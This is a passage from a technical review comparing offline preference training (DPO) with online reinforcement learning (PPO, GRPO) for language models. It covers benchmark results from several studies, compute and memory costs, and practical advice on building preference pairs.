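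The proved gap has a limited scope, however. It relies on a method that restricts the reward model to $k$ features, which takes a lot of computation. The guarantee for the efficient alternative is weaker than $d/n$ at the sample sizes where the limit on DPO applies. More practical support for the gap comes from a test with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, in which a separate reward model gained an advantage over DPO's implicit reward as the data became scarcer.

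### When the reference model prefers the rejected answer

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, add a condition that a developer can check pair by pair. The optimal policy prefers the answer that people preferred only if

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}>-\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

Suppose the rewards for two answers differ by 1. With $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy still ranks the pair correctly if the reference model makes the rejected answer up to 22,000 times as likely as the preferred one. With $\beta=1$, the limit is only 2.7 times. Long answers can easily exceed even the looser limit. If the preferred answer is 20 tokens longer and each extra token has a probability of one half, the extra length alone makes it about a million times less likely.

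The derivation of DPO never uses the condition, so it does not support Yang and colleagues' conclusion that DPO and the two-stage route optimise different objectives when the condition fails. With enough Bradley–Terry data and a sufficiently expressive model, both routes still lead to the same policy, which gives the rejected answer a higher probability than the preferred one. The condition is therefore more useful for checking $\beta$ and the reference model than for choosing between the methods. It also explains how the DPO loss can fall steadily while the model remains more likely to give the rejected answer.

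### Conditions that favour each method

Shi and colleagues' analysis suggests a test a developer can run before starting online training. Each route produces the best policy for the reward it has learned, so the route with the more accurate reward should produce the better policy. The developer can set some comparisons aside, fit both a reward model and a DPO model to the rest, and see which better predicts the choices in the held-out set. In Swamy and colleagues' experiments, the models that did better on held-out comparisons were also better at picking the best of many new summaries. The developer should also sample answers from the DPO model and have them judged, because the Hamiltonian-cycle model ranked answers almost perfectly but wrote none correctly.

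| What to check | Favours a fixed dataset | Favours online RL |
|---|---|---|
| Compared answers | The reference model wrote them, and they include the kinds of answer the trained model gives | Another model wrote them, or they omit kinds of answer the trained model gives |
| Fresh samples from the DPO model | Good answers, with a small KL divergence from the reference | Poor or unfamiliar answers, with a large KL divergence |
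| Held-out comparisons | DPO's implicit reward predicts them as well as a reward model does | A separate reward model predicts them clearly better |
| Task | Short answers, or answers that are as hard to judge as to write | Long answers that are much easier to judge than to write |
| Available scorer | Only a weak reward model | A verifier, a reliable source of new labels, or a judge that is good at the task |
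| Model being trained | Large, with all its parameters trainable | Small, or with many parameters frozen |

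## How much quality online training adds

There are theoretical reasons to expect better results from online training on many tasks, but the size of the improvement has to be measured. The experiment must start online and offline training from the same model and use the same prompts and scorer for both. Ideally the loss is also the same, so that the only difference is how recently the answers were generated. Lanchantin and colleagues came closest to this design, and their results make it easier to interpret most other comparisons, which change several things at once.

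### One loss, with older and newer answers

Every run started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. Lanchantin and colleagues kept the DPO loss and varied $s$, the number of steps between updates to the copy of the model that generates answers. They also ran GRPO at $s=1$.

For maths, a program checked the answers. The tests were Math500 (500 competition problems), AMC23 (problems from a 2023 American school competition) and 1,980 problems held back from NuminaMath, the training collection. Each score is the percentage of correct answers over 50 attempts per problem.

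| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO ($s=\infty$) | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO ($s=100$) | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO ($s=10$) | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO ($s=1$) | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO ($s=1$) | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Offline DPO raised the Math500 score by 6.3 points and online DPO added another 5.0, so a little over half of the total gain came from the offline run. The semi-online and online runs are within 1.7 points of each other on Math500, where the reported errors are 1 to 2 points. On AMC23 the errors are 4 to 7 points, too large to rank the methods. These errors cover only the randomness in sampling answers, and repeating the training could add more variation.

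For open-ended chat, a reward model scored the answers. In the two tests, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, a judge model compares each answer with one from a baseline model. Lanchantin and colleagues used GPT-4 and GPT-4o as judges and reported AlpacaEval figures corrected for answer length.

| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
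| Starting model | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO ($s=\infty$) | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO ($s=10$) | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO ($s=5$) | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO ($s=1$) | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO ($s=1$) | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

(The original table appears to have its two middle column headings swapped. The headings here agree with the scores that the paper gives elsewhere for the same models.)

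The gap between offline and online DPO is larger here than in maths, but its size depends heavily on the test and the judge. It is 30 points on AlpacaEval with GPT-4 as the judge, and 12 on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o.

In both domains, the age of the answers made much more difference than the loss. On Math500, refreshing the copy every 100 steps while keeping the DPO loss added 5.2 points to the offline score. Switching from DPO to GRPO while keeping the answers current lowered the score by 0.6 points. The loss mattered more in chat, where GRPO trailed online DPO in three columns and led in the fourth. Even so, GRPO beat offline DPO by at least 16 points in every column. Lanchantin and colleagues also tried averaging the DPO loss over every correct–wrong pair in a group, and adding the GRPO loss to that average. Neither made a substantial difference in maths. They didn't run an offline version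 of GRPO, so the effect of fresh answers is clear only for the DPO loss.

The answers did not have to come from the latest model. In maths, a copy up to 100 steps old did as well as a current one. In chat, training was unstable when the copy was refreshed every 100 steps, but refreshing it every 5 or 10 steps came close to fully online training on most measures. The exception was Arena-Hard with GPT-4o, where the 10-step run was 7 points behind.

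Other factors may explain part of the gap. The chat runs used only 1,000 prompts for 1,500 steps, which is about 47 passes through the prompts, so a much larger fixed dataset might have helped the offline run. In some runs, the reference model was also updated along with the copy that writes answers, which lets the trained model move further from its starting point. All the results come from one starting model.

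### How far to trust the chat scores

The chat results also depend on automated judgments. The reward model used in training helped choose which checkpoint to keep, and other language models judged the results. The reward model favoured long answers, and the online models' answers grew longer during training. Lanchantin and colleagues corrected for length when choosing checkpoints, but a judge can have other biases that a trained model learns to satisfy.

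Two comparisons suggest some caution about the chat gains, which reflect how much the judges liked the model's answers. After online DPO on chat prompts, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 62.8 on AlpacaEval with GPT-4o as judge, compared with 43.5 for Meta's 70-billion-parameter model from the same family. The same training cut the smaller model's Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on chat and maths together avoided this loss. Lanchantin and colleagues tested a chat-trained model on maths only for online DPO, so it is unclear whether the offline chat model lost less.

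### Would more fixed data close the gap?

Tang, Guo and colleagues had already tested whether the amount and variety of data explain the gap, using older and smaller models (*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, 2024). They trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model to stand in for human judgement and used it to relabel public comparison datasets. The offline method trained directly on those labels. The online method used the same labels to train a smaller preference model, which then judged fresh answers. Both methods used IPO, which is closely related to DPO but has a squared loss, and the models being trained had 770 million parameters.

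Tang and colleagues compared win rates at equal KL divergence from the SFT model, so that neither method could win just by moving further from it. Online training generally did better at the same distance, and its best result was higher on all four datasets. The lead was clear for summarisation and helpfulness, and smaller for harmlessness and for Chat Arena, a collection of votes on chatbot answers. Tang and colleagues tried a range of settings for the offline method and only one for the online method, so the tuning favoured offline training. Both methods showed over-optimisation, with the win rate rising at first and then falling as the model moved further from the SFT model.

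They then tested five explanations:

| Proposed explanation | Test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Online training covers more kinds of answer | Save all the answers from an online run, shuffle them and train offline on them | Little improvement, except on Chat Arena |
| The answers in the fixed dataset are too poor | Train offline on pairs written by the finished online model | Win rates stayed low |
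| The offline model is a less accurate judge than a separate preference model | Compare judging accuracy with win rates | It was less accurate, but offline models that judged better did not write better |
| The loss pushes preferred and rejected answers apart | Imitate only the preferred answers | The gap remained, except on Chat Arena |
| The models are too small | Train models of 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly |

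The shuffled dataset is the most informative test. It contained the same answers and labels as the online run, and training on them in their original order would have reproduced that run update by update. Shuffling changed only their order, which had ensured that the model always learned from answers it was currently likely to write. More fixed data would therefore not have been enough in most of these experiments. Light shuffling did no harm, which fits Lanchantin and colleagues' finding that somewhat old answers work about as well as new ones.

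When the model only imitated the preferred answers, however, offline training on the shuffled data roughly matched online training. Coverage therefore explains more of the gap for the imitation loss than for IPO.

Offline training worked best when at least one answer in each pair came from the SFT model, even though the finished online model wrote much better answers. A developer who can only train offline should therefore collect answers similar to the SFT model's own, rather than assume that the strongest available model is the best source.

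### PPO against DPO in 2024

Two other studies from 2024 compared PPO with DPO and found very different gaps between them. Xu and colleagues tested both methods on dialogue and programming tasks, along with an iterated version of DPO in which the model wrote new answers for each round.

| Task and measure | SFT | DPO | Iterated DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue: average reward | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
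| APPS, introductory problems: pass@5 | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| APPS, competition problems: pass@5 | 3.9% | – | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| CodeContests: problems solved | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

The dialogue model had 7 billion parameters and the programming models had 34 billion. Pass@5 is the chance that at least one of five programs is correct. For CodeContests, each model generated 1,000 programs per problem and could submit ten after running the programs on public tests.

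In dialogue, PPO had a moderate lead over DPO, winning 42% of direct comparisons judged by GPT-4 to DPO's 30%, with the rest tied. The gap in programming was wide, but the training data differed as well as the algorithm. The CodeContests pairs were programs from the dataset, not the model's own attempts, and the DPO model ended up writing meaningless fragments. For APPS, iterated DPO used the model's own programs, but took the dataset's solution as the preferred answer when none of them was correct. In Lanchantin and colleagues' maths experiments, online DPO did as well as GRPO, which suggests that the DPO loss is not inherently unsuitable for tasks whose answers can be checked.

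PPO's lead also depended on careful tuning. With a basic setup and a batch size of 64, PPO cut the score on introductory APPS problems from 38.6% to 18.0%, well below iterated DPO. Normalising the advantages brought the score back to 38.1%, a larger batch raised it to 42.3%, and slowly updating the reference model raised it to 44.4%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, even tuned PPO did not beat SFT.

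In one safety experiment, the source of the preference pairs made a large difference to DPO's results. When DPO started from a model that had not been trained on the safety dataset, the resulting model gave safe answers 55.4% of the time. Fine-tuning the starting model on the safe answers before DPO raised this to 71.8%, and four rounds of DPO on the model's own answers raised it to 99.9%. PPO from the same fine-tuned model was about as safe and much more helpful.

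Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a much smaller difference in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model on each of five preference datasets, once with DPO and once with PPO. Across the datasets and 11 benchmarks, PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average. It did better in coding (+2.9), safety (+2.3) and reasoning (+1.3), about the same in instruction following and factual knowledge, and worse in truthfulness (−2.5). Nearly all of the safety gain came from one dataset of Chatbot Arena votes, on which DPO had made the model much less safe.

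The choice of data mattered far more. Ivison and colleagues tried DPO on a wider set of preference datasets, and the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 for the SFT model. In the direct comparison, DPO on the best dataset beat PPO on each of the other four, where PPO scored at most 58.7. A larger reward model raised PPO's score on school maths problems from 53.0 to 58.0, but raised its overall average by only 0.6.

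These results are all for models from before 2025, and the benchmark average hides larger differences on particular tasks. Even so, a developer with poor comparisons would probably gain more from replacing them than from using them to train a reward model for PPO.

### Comparisons from 2026

Recent work has found large gaps between online and offline training on tasks where a program can check the answer. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a Swiss family of open models, compares several methods starting from the same 8-billion-parameter SFT model. On IFEval, which tests whether answers obey instructions such as a word limit, the SFT model scored 80.2, offline DPO 80.0, online DPO 86.1, and online RL with automatic checks 85.8. On Multi-IF, which tests instruction following over several turns, the SFT model scored 74.0, offline DPO 77.2, online DPO 81.4, and online RL 83.0.

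In the online DPO run, a language model scored each answer by how well it served the request, with no constraint checker. The run matched RL with a checker, which is more evidence that the source of the answers matters more than the loss. The comparison isn't strict, though, because fewer than a quarter of the RL prompts were about instruction following, and the rest covered maths, code and other tasks.

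The largest gap comes from Chen, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*. They trained models on 3,500 questions about cause and effect, such as how likely an outcome would have been under a different treatment. Each question has a numerical answer that a program can check. Their main model, with 14 billion parameters, scored 51.0% after a short initial round of SFT. From there, DPO reached 52.4%, more SFT 70.2%, PPO 92.1% and GRPO 93.5%. GRPO also did best, and DPO worst, with four other models:

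| Model | Before training | DPO | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 15.4% | 37.3% | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 29.6% | 58.3% | 72.7% | 91.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 21.3% | 35.7% | 56.0% | 86.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 15.1% | 6.7% | 41.1% | 51.1% |

The 41-point gap between DPO and GRPO on the main model overstates the benefit of training online. A much larger model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote both answers in every DPO pair, so the data was off-policy. When DeepSeek-R1 kept getting a question right, Chen and colleagues used one of its wordy or incomplete solutions with a correct result as the rejected answer. SFT also used fixed data, with preferred answers built in the same way, but beat DPO by 18 points. GRPO's 23-point lead over SFT is perhaps a fairer estimate, although it also includes the difference between imitating solutions and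 learning from scores. A DPO run on the model's own answers would have separated these effects.

The online gains carried over to harder versions of the questions. When Chen and colleagues removed the sentence naming the quantity to calculate, the online models lost 3.2 points on average, compared with 24.0 for the offline preference methods and 30.7 for SFT. None of the methods changed the main model's average on three general maths benchmarks by more than 2 points.

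Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, found a less consistent advantage for online RL. Li trained small Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The offline methods used pairs of answers generated by the models themselves. At 1.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO scored 58.0% on GSM8K, against 54.4% for SFT and 49.1% for DPO. On MATH, a harder set not used in training, five methods finished within 0.54 points of each other and online RL came fourth. At 0.5 billion parameters, DPO was slightly ahead of GRPO even on GSM8K.

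Li's GSM8K scores partly measure whether an answer follows the expected format. The 3-billion-parameter starting model scored 10.7% under strict marking and 62.9% when the marker accepted other formats, so some of the online lead may come from learning the format. Online training also did not guarantee a good result. Two other online algorithms scored 39.6% and 5.2% at 1.5 billion parameters. Li did not run online RL on the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models, so it is unknown whether the gap would persist at those sizes. The choice of offline loss made little difference. None of the 20 variants tested at 1.5 billion parameters was significantly better than ordinary DPO.

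### Where offline training keeps up

The clearest case of offline training doing at least as well as online training is *CroCo* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026). The researchers had models of 3 and 9 billion parameters write 64 answers to each prompt and scored the answers with a reward model. They paired the best answer with one that was clearly worse, but not necessarily the worst, and trained the models on these pairs with offline DPO. According to the stronger of two judge models, the 9-billion-parameter model won 54% to 58% of comparisons with its starting point in each of seven European languages, and the smaller model won 56% to 66%. Online preference training did not improve on these results.

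The pairs were on-policy at the start and came from many samples, the kind of fixed dataset Tang and colleagues found most useful. The total improvement was modest, so there was less for online training to add. The reward model may also have limited the online run, since its preference training was only in English.

Online training can lose its advantage if the scorer is poor. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) compared a dedicated reward model with a weak teacher model as scorers for online DPO on a 3-billion-parameter model. Results were substantially worse with the teacher. Both scorers had about half a billion parameters, so the difference came from how they had learned to judge.

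A good scorer may also provide much of its benefit without repeated sampling. Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, trained a separate preference model and then taught its judgements to the main model offline. The resulting model performed comparably to one trained with iterated DPO and took about 42% less time to train. Zhang concludes that the separate preference model is a key reason for iterated DPO's lead. Tang and colleagues, however, found that improving an offline model's judging accuracy did not improve its answers. The two findings are compatible if a separate model gives better training targets than the original labels do, but neither study tests that directly.

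Some developers choose DPO because their online run does not work well. *StatLLaMA* (2026), for example, describes a language model for statistics whose developers tried GRPO, ran into several problems and switched to DPO. Those problems were a good practical reason to switch, but they are little evidence of how a well-tuned online run would have compared.

### How the gap depends on the task

When a program can check the answers, online training usually scores several points higher than offline DPO on problems similar to those used in training. The best estimates are the 5 points on Math500 and the 6 on IFEval. Gaps of 20 points or more have come from experiments in which another model or people wrote the offline pairs, and better pairs might have removed much of the difference. Li's MATH result is a reason to test the model on new kinds of problem before assuming that it reasons better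 in general.

For open-ended chat, the gain is harder to predict. Lanchantin and colleagues measured gains of 12 to 30 points with model judges, whereas Ivison and colleagues found almost no average difference in instruction following. The starting models, reward models and tests all differed, so these figures do not give a reliable range. The case for online training is stronger when the scorer is good and the developer also tracks skills that the scorer does not measure, such as maths. If the comparisons are poor, improving them should come first.

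There is little direct evidence on narrow changes of style, such as making a model's answers shorter or more formal. Offline DPO seems a sensible default, because the starting model can usually write examples of both the old and the new style, and the answers don't have to become better in other ways. In Swamy and colleagues' experiment with two-word summaries, an online round added only about 1 point, which offers some indirect support. This advice doesn't extend to following a different formatting rule in every prompt, which is a broader skill than adopting one style. Offline DPO did not improve IFEval results at all.

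## What each method costs in data and compute

In offline preference training, developers collect and score answers once, when they build the dataset. Online RL needs new answers and new scores at every step of every run.

| Part of the bill | Offline DPO | Online RL |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Comparisons of fixed answers | Comparisons for a reward model, or problems with checkable answers |
| Generating answers | Once, before training | At every step |
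| Scoring answers | Once, before training | At every step |
| Gradient updates | Similar to SFT, plus a pass through the reference model | Similar to SFT, plus a critic in PPO |
| Models in memory | Two | One to four, plus copies that generate answers |
| Engineering | Close to SFT | Generation servers, scorers and constant transfers of new weights |

### Labels and scores

Labelling comparisons takes the same work whether they train a reward model or go directly into DPO. Some preference datasets need no labels. In *Olmo 3*, a paper on a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) made 200,000 preference pairs by taking each preferred answer from a 32-billion-parameter model and each rejected answer from a 0.6-billion-parameter one. They assumed that the larger model's answers were better overall, so nobody had to compare them.

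Verifiable rewards shift the work from labelling to preparing problems. For part of their coding data, Ettinger and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite each problem, solve it and write tests. They kept only the problems whose solutions passed more than 80% of the tests.

Checking a final answer against a reference takes almost no compute, and a reward model needs only one pass over each answer. A judge model that writes out an assessment needs much more compute. Olmo 3's judge for chat prompts had 32 billion parameters, even when the model in training had only 7 billion, and could write up to 2,048 tokens about each answer. *SetGRPO* (2026) reports an 82-second GRPO step in which generation took 48 seconds, grading took 18 and everything else took 16.

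### Updates and memory

The offline update itself can be cheap. In *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (2026), a DPO run on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took 4 hours 20 minutes on four A100 GPUs. That is about 17 GPU-hours, or roughly $35 at $2 per GPU-hour. SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, took 27% less time on the same hardware. These figures exclude the cost of making the dataset.

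Memory depends mainly on how many models the developer trains. As Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, explain, a trainable model needs room for gradients and optimiser data as well as its weights, whereas a frozen model needs neither. A common setup uses about 16 bytes per trainable parameter and 2 per frozen one. If every model has 7 billion parameters, the totals are:

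| Setup | Trainable | Frozen | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with a verifier and no KL penalty | Policy | None | 112 GB |
| DPO | Policy | Reference | 126 GB |
| GRPO with a reward model and KL penalty | Policy | Reference, reward model | 140 GB |
| PPO | Policy, critic | Reference, reward model | 252 GB |

These totals exclude the intermediate results stored during training and the memory that online methods need to generate answers. Because the dataset never changes, a DPO developer can compute the reference model's probabilities once and store them, which avoids keeping that model in memory during training.

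Dropping the critic saves a lot of memory but little time. In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026), one online batch took 14.1 minutes with PPO and 12.9 minutes with GRPO, which has no critic. Even iterated SFT, which has no reinforcement learning update, took 11.8 minutes.

### Why generation takes so long

Generation should take fewer arithmetic operations than training. By Besta and colleagues' count, generating a token takes roughly one forward pass, and training on a token takes about three times as many operations.

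Generation uses GPUs less efficiently than updates do. A GPU can process all of an answer's tokens in parallel during an update because the answer already exists, but in generation each token depends on the ones before it, so the GPU has to read the model's weights from memory again for every new token. *SortedRL* (2026) identifies this memory traffic as the main limit on generation speed. In a benchmark of Olmo 3's final RL system, the GPUs generating answers used 43% of their memory bandwidth but only 1% of their arithmetic capacity. Olmo 3's pretraining used more than 40% of its GPUs' arithmetic capacity.

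Answers also vary in length, and with static batching the system waits for the longest answer in a batch before starting the next. Olmo 3's answers averaged 14,628 tokens with a limit of about 32,000. Ettinger and colleagues calculate that static batching would therefore have wasted up to 54% of the generation compute.

The measured share of training time spent on generation varies with the workload. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) reports 49% on ordinary requests and 58% on requests with long reasoning, and cites other measurements from 70% to over 90%. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) reports a share of at least half even for a small model with 1.5 billion parameters.

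### What Olmo 3's online runs cost

The 7-billion-parameter reasoning model used seven machines to generate answers and two to train, with eight GPUs in each. The training machines spent 75% of their time waiting for data. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that generation used about 14 times as much compute as training, counting only the time the training machines were busy. For the 32-billion-parameter model, with 20 machines generating and 8 training, they give a ratio of about 5. The same 75% waiting time would imply a ratio of 10, so the second estimate is less certain. A developer who rents the machines also pays while they wait, so the ratios of rental cost are only 3.5 and 2.5.

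Better engineering made a large difference. The 7-billion-parameter run first took about 15 days, and a repeat with newer infrastructure reached similar performance in 6. The benchmark shows the effect of each improvement on a single generating machine:

| System | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| Previous system (OLMo 2) | 881 |
| + continuous batching | 975 |
| + better threading | 1,358 |
| + in-flight updates | 2,949 |

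Continuous batching starts a new answer as soon as another finishes. In-flight updates load new weights without stopping generation, so one version of the model may begin an answer and a later version finish it. This change alone more than doubled the speed.

Even with these improvements, online RL cost far more than DPO. At 32 billion parameters, one DPO run took at most 18 hours on 64 GPUs, or about 1,200 GPU-hours. The first RL run took about 5 days on 224 GPUs, or 27,000 GPU-hours, including at least a day lost to instability. Ettinger and colleagues later continued it for another 21 days, which added 113,000 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, the DPO run would cost about $2,300, the first RL run $54,000 and the continuation $226,000. The DPO figure excludes the cost of generating the preference pairs.

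### A worked count of generated tokens

To compare the two methods' generation costs, take Olmo 3's 200,000 preference pairs and its 7-billion-parameter online run, with these assumptions:

- Each pair needs two new answers, and the developer discards none.
- Every answer has 14,628 tokens, the mean in Olmo 3's online training. Ettinger and colleagues give no mean for the DPO answers, only cut-offs of about 16,000 tokens for the smaller model and 8,000 for the larger.
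- The online run has 1,400 steps, with 64 prompts per step and 8 answers per prompt.
- The count leaves out prompts, judges' comments and groups discarded because all their answers scored the same.

$$\text{Offline: } 200{,}000\times 2\times 14{,}628\approx 5.9\text{ billion tokens}$$

$$\text{Online: } 1{,}400\times 64\times 8\times 14{,}628\approx 10.5\text{ billion tokens}$$

The online run generates only 1.8 times as many tokens as DPO. If the DPO answers averaged 8,000 tokens, the ratio would be 3.3. If the online run had to discard and replace half of its groups, its total would double to 21 billion tokens.

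The offline dataset might even take more computation to generate. A forward pass needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, and a 32-billion-parameter model wrote half of the offline answers. On that basis, generating the pairs takes about 30% more arithmetic than generating the online run's answers. Offline training saves on generation mainly because the developer can use the same answers again:

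| Plan | Offline tokens | Online tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One 7-billion-parameter run | 5.9 billion | 10.5 billion |
| Four such runs, to compare learning rates | 5.9 billion | 41.9 billion |
| One 32-billion-parameter run of 2,300 steps, with 128 prompts per step | 5.9 billion | 34.5 billion |

Preparing for online training can also take a lot of compute. Before the 7-billion-parameter run, Ettinger and colleagues generated eight answers per prompt so they could remove the easy prompts. If they did this for all 104,869 prompts in the final set, they generated about 839,000 answers, more than the 716,800 in the run itself.

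### What changes the balance

If answers were 500 tokens long, the same online run would generate 0.36 billion tokens instead of 10.5 billion. A developer who could not pay for online training on long reasoning may therefore be able to afford it for short chat answers.

One DPO dataset can be used to train several models, and Ettinger and colleagues used theirs for both of their model sizes. Developers who train online usually discard the rollouts after each update. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) studies saved rollouts as another record of what the model learned, alongside its weights. If later models could learn as much from those rollouts, one online run could be enough for all of them. The order of the rollouts might matter, though, as it did in Tang and colleagues' shuffling test.

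Asynchronous systems can generate new answers while training on earlier ones, which reduces waiting but makes the data slightly off-policy. Gholipour and colleagues list a 2.8-fold gain in throughput for one such system, AReaL, and a 10.7-fold gain in step speed for another, LlamaRL, with a 405-billion-parameter model. Semi-online maths runs by Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that some delay may do little harm.

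If a judge costs one cent per call, comparing the answers in 200,000 pairs would cost $2,000 once, while scoring every answer in the 7-billion-parameter run would cost about $7,200 each time.

When a model uses tools or controls a robot, each rollout also includes the time the environment takes to respond. In *OGPO*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot-control model offline on recorded attempts at simulated tasks, giving more weight to actions that led to progress. Training for four groups of tasks took about 68 hours on four RTX 4090 GPUs, or 272 GPU-hours. Online GRPO took about 175 hours on eight A100s, or 1,400 GPU-hours, for just one group, though the hardware is too different for an exact ratio. The offline model succeeded on 97.1% of tasks, against 98.0% for a model trained with online PPO, whose training compute Gao and colleagues do not report. The offline data also included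 failed attempts, which someone had to collect first.

### Which budget is short?

Sample efficiency is the quality a developer gets per label or rollout, and compute efficiency is the quality per GPU-hour. Gholipour and colleagues' breakdown of a synchronous run shows how the two can diverge:

$$T_{\text{total}}=\sum_{t=1}^{N}\big(T_{\text{generate}}+T_{\text{score}}+T_{\text{update}}+T_{\text{transfer}}\big)$$

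A method can reduce the number of steps $N$ while making each step slower. Cutting rollouts may also save less time than expected, because the other terms remain. GRESO, which skips prompts it predicts will be uninformative, needed 3.35 times fewer rollouts but made training only twice as fast. Gholipour and colleagues compare 80 methods and find both kinds of gain reported for only 12.

*SetGRPO* reports better sample efficiency, but whether it also improves compute efficiency is unclear. Its method raised the average benchmark score from 55.4 to 60.3 with the same generation time per step, but used 28.6 GPU-hours instead of 22.8. A fairer test would give ordinary GRPO the extra 5.8 hours. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) does compare methods at similar compute. Its method, DENPO, scored 57.9 on a version of AlpacaEval after 47.9 GPU-hours, while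 a rival scored 45.6 after 45.9.

In Swamy and colleagues' summarisation experiments, online training got better results than offline training from the same human comparisons by using more compute to generate new answers. A shortage of labels is therefore not in itself a reason to train offline, and a developer with few labels but plenty of GPUs should consider training a reward model and using it online.

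Offline training is the sensible choice when the compute budget is small, especially if a suitable dataset already exists. It also suits a developer who needs to train many versions of a model, has to pay for every judgement, or works with a slow environment. A small team may prefer it even with enough GPUs, because fast online training takes a lot of engineering. Online RL is easiest to justify when a cheap automatic check is available and the developer has enough compute to keep generating answers for one important model.

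## Running the offline stage

An offline run takes little enough compute that a developer can try several versions. Most of the effort should go into the preference pairs, since the choice of dataset made far more difference in Ivison and colleagues' tests than the choice between DPO and PPO. The developer also has to set β, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, decide whether to add an imitation loss, and choose when to stop. These decisions are much the same whether DPO is the final training stage or is followed by online RL.

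### Where the pairs come from

Tang and colleagues found that offline training worked best when at least one answer in each pair came from the SFT model. Two large recent projects, Olmo 3 and Thomson, also relied heavily on answers from other models. Thomson is a family of models that Thomson Reuters built for legal, tax and journalistic work by further training open-weight Qwen models.

In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) used part of their preference data to restore general skills that earlier training had weakened. Several open-weight models answered each prompt, and a judge model compared the answers in pairs. The top-ranked answer became the preferred one. The rejected answer was the one from the model being trained if it ranked third or lower, and the runner-up otherwise. The developers excluded answers from the judge's own model family because a judge may favour them.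 For another part of the data, they generated questions from expert-written documents and gave the judge access to the source, so that it could reject answers that were fluent but substantively wrong.

The mixture of prompts also matters, and its effects can be hard to predict. When Ettinger and colleagues added more coding prompts to Olmo 3's preference data, the model's coding scores fell. They chose a mixture by testing nine candidates. The Thomson developers used Bayesian optimisation, in which a statistical model predicts the results of untried mixtures and is used to choose which to test next. They maximised the geometric mean of the scores on a set of tasks, which penalises a weak skill more than an ordinary average does. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.3.

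The search raised this measure from 0.20 for a hand-made mixture to 0.70. However, the mixture that worked best on a small trial model did worse than the hand-made mixture on the large model. Small-scale tests can narrow the options, but the final comparison should use the model the developer intends to train.

### How different the two answers should be

Ettinger and colleagues built many of Olmo 3's preference pairs using delta learning, the principle that the difference in quality between two answers matters more than the quality of either one. The preferred answers were generated by Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones by the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B. To test the principle, the researchers trained a development version of their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model either to imitate the preferred answers or, using DPO, to prefer them to the rejected ones. The averages below cover ten benchmarks,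 including AIME 2025 (competition maths), LiveCodeBench (programming) and IFEval (following precise instructions).

| Model | Average | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 83.2 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 35.1 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 62.3 |
| Olmo 3 before this stage | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| After imitating the preferred answers | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
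| After DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

Imitating the preferred answers lowered the score on all ten benchmarks, even though a much stronger model had written them. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the answers were weaker than the SFT data Olmo 3 had already learned from. DPO used the same preferred answers but raised seven scores and lowered three. One of the three was IFEval, which ended slightly lower than after imitation.

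The DPO gradient helps to explain why an answer that is not worth imitating can still be useful in a pair. Each update pushes towards one answer and away from the other, so habits that both Qwen models share largely cancel out, leaving the difference between strong and weak reasoning.

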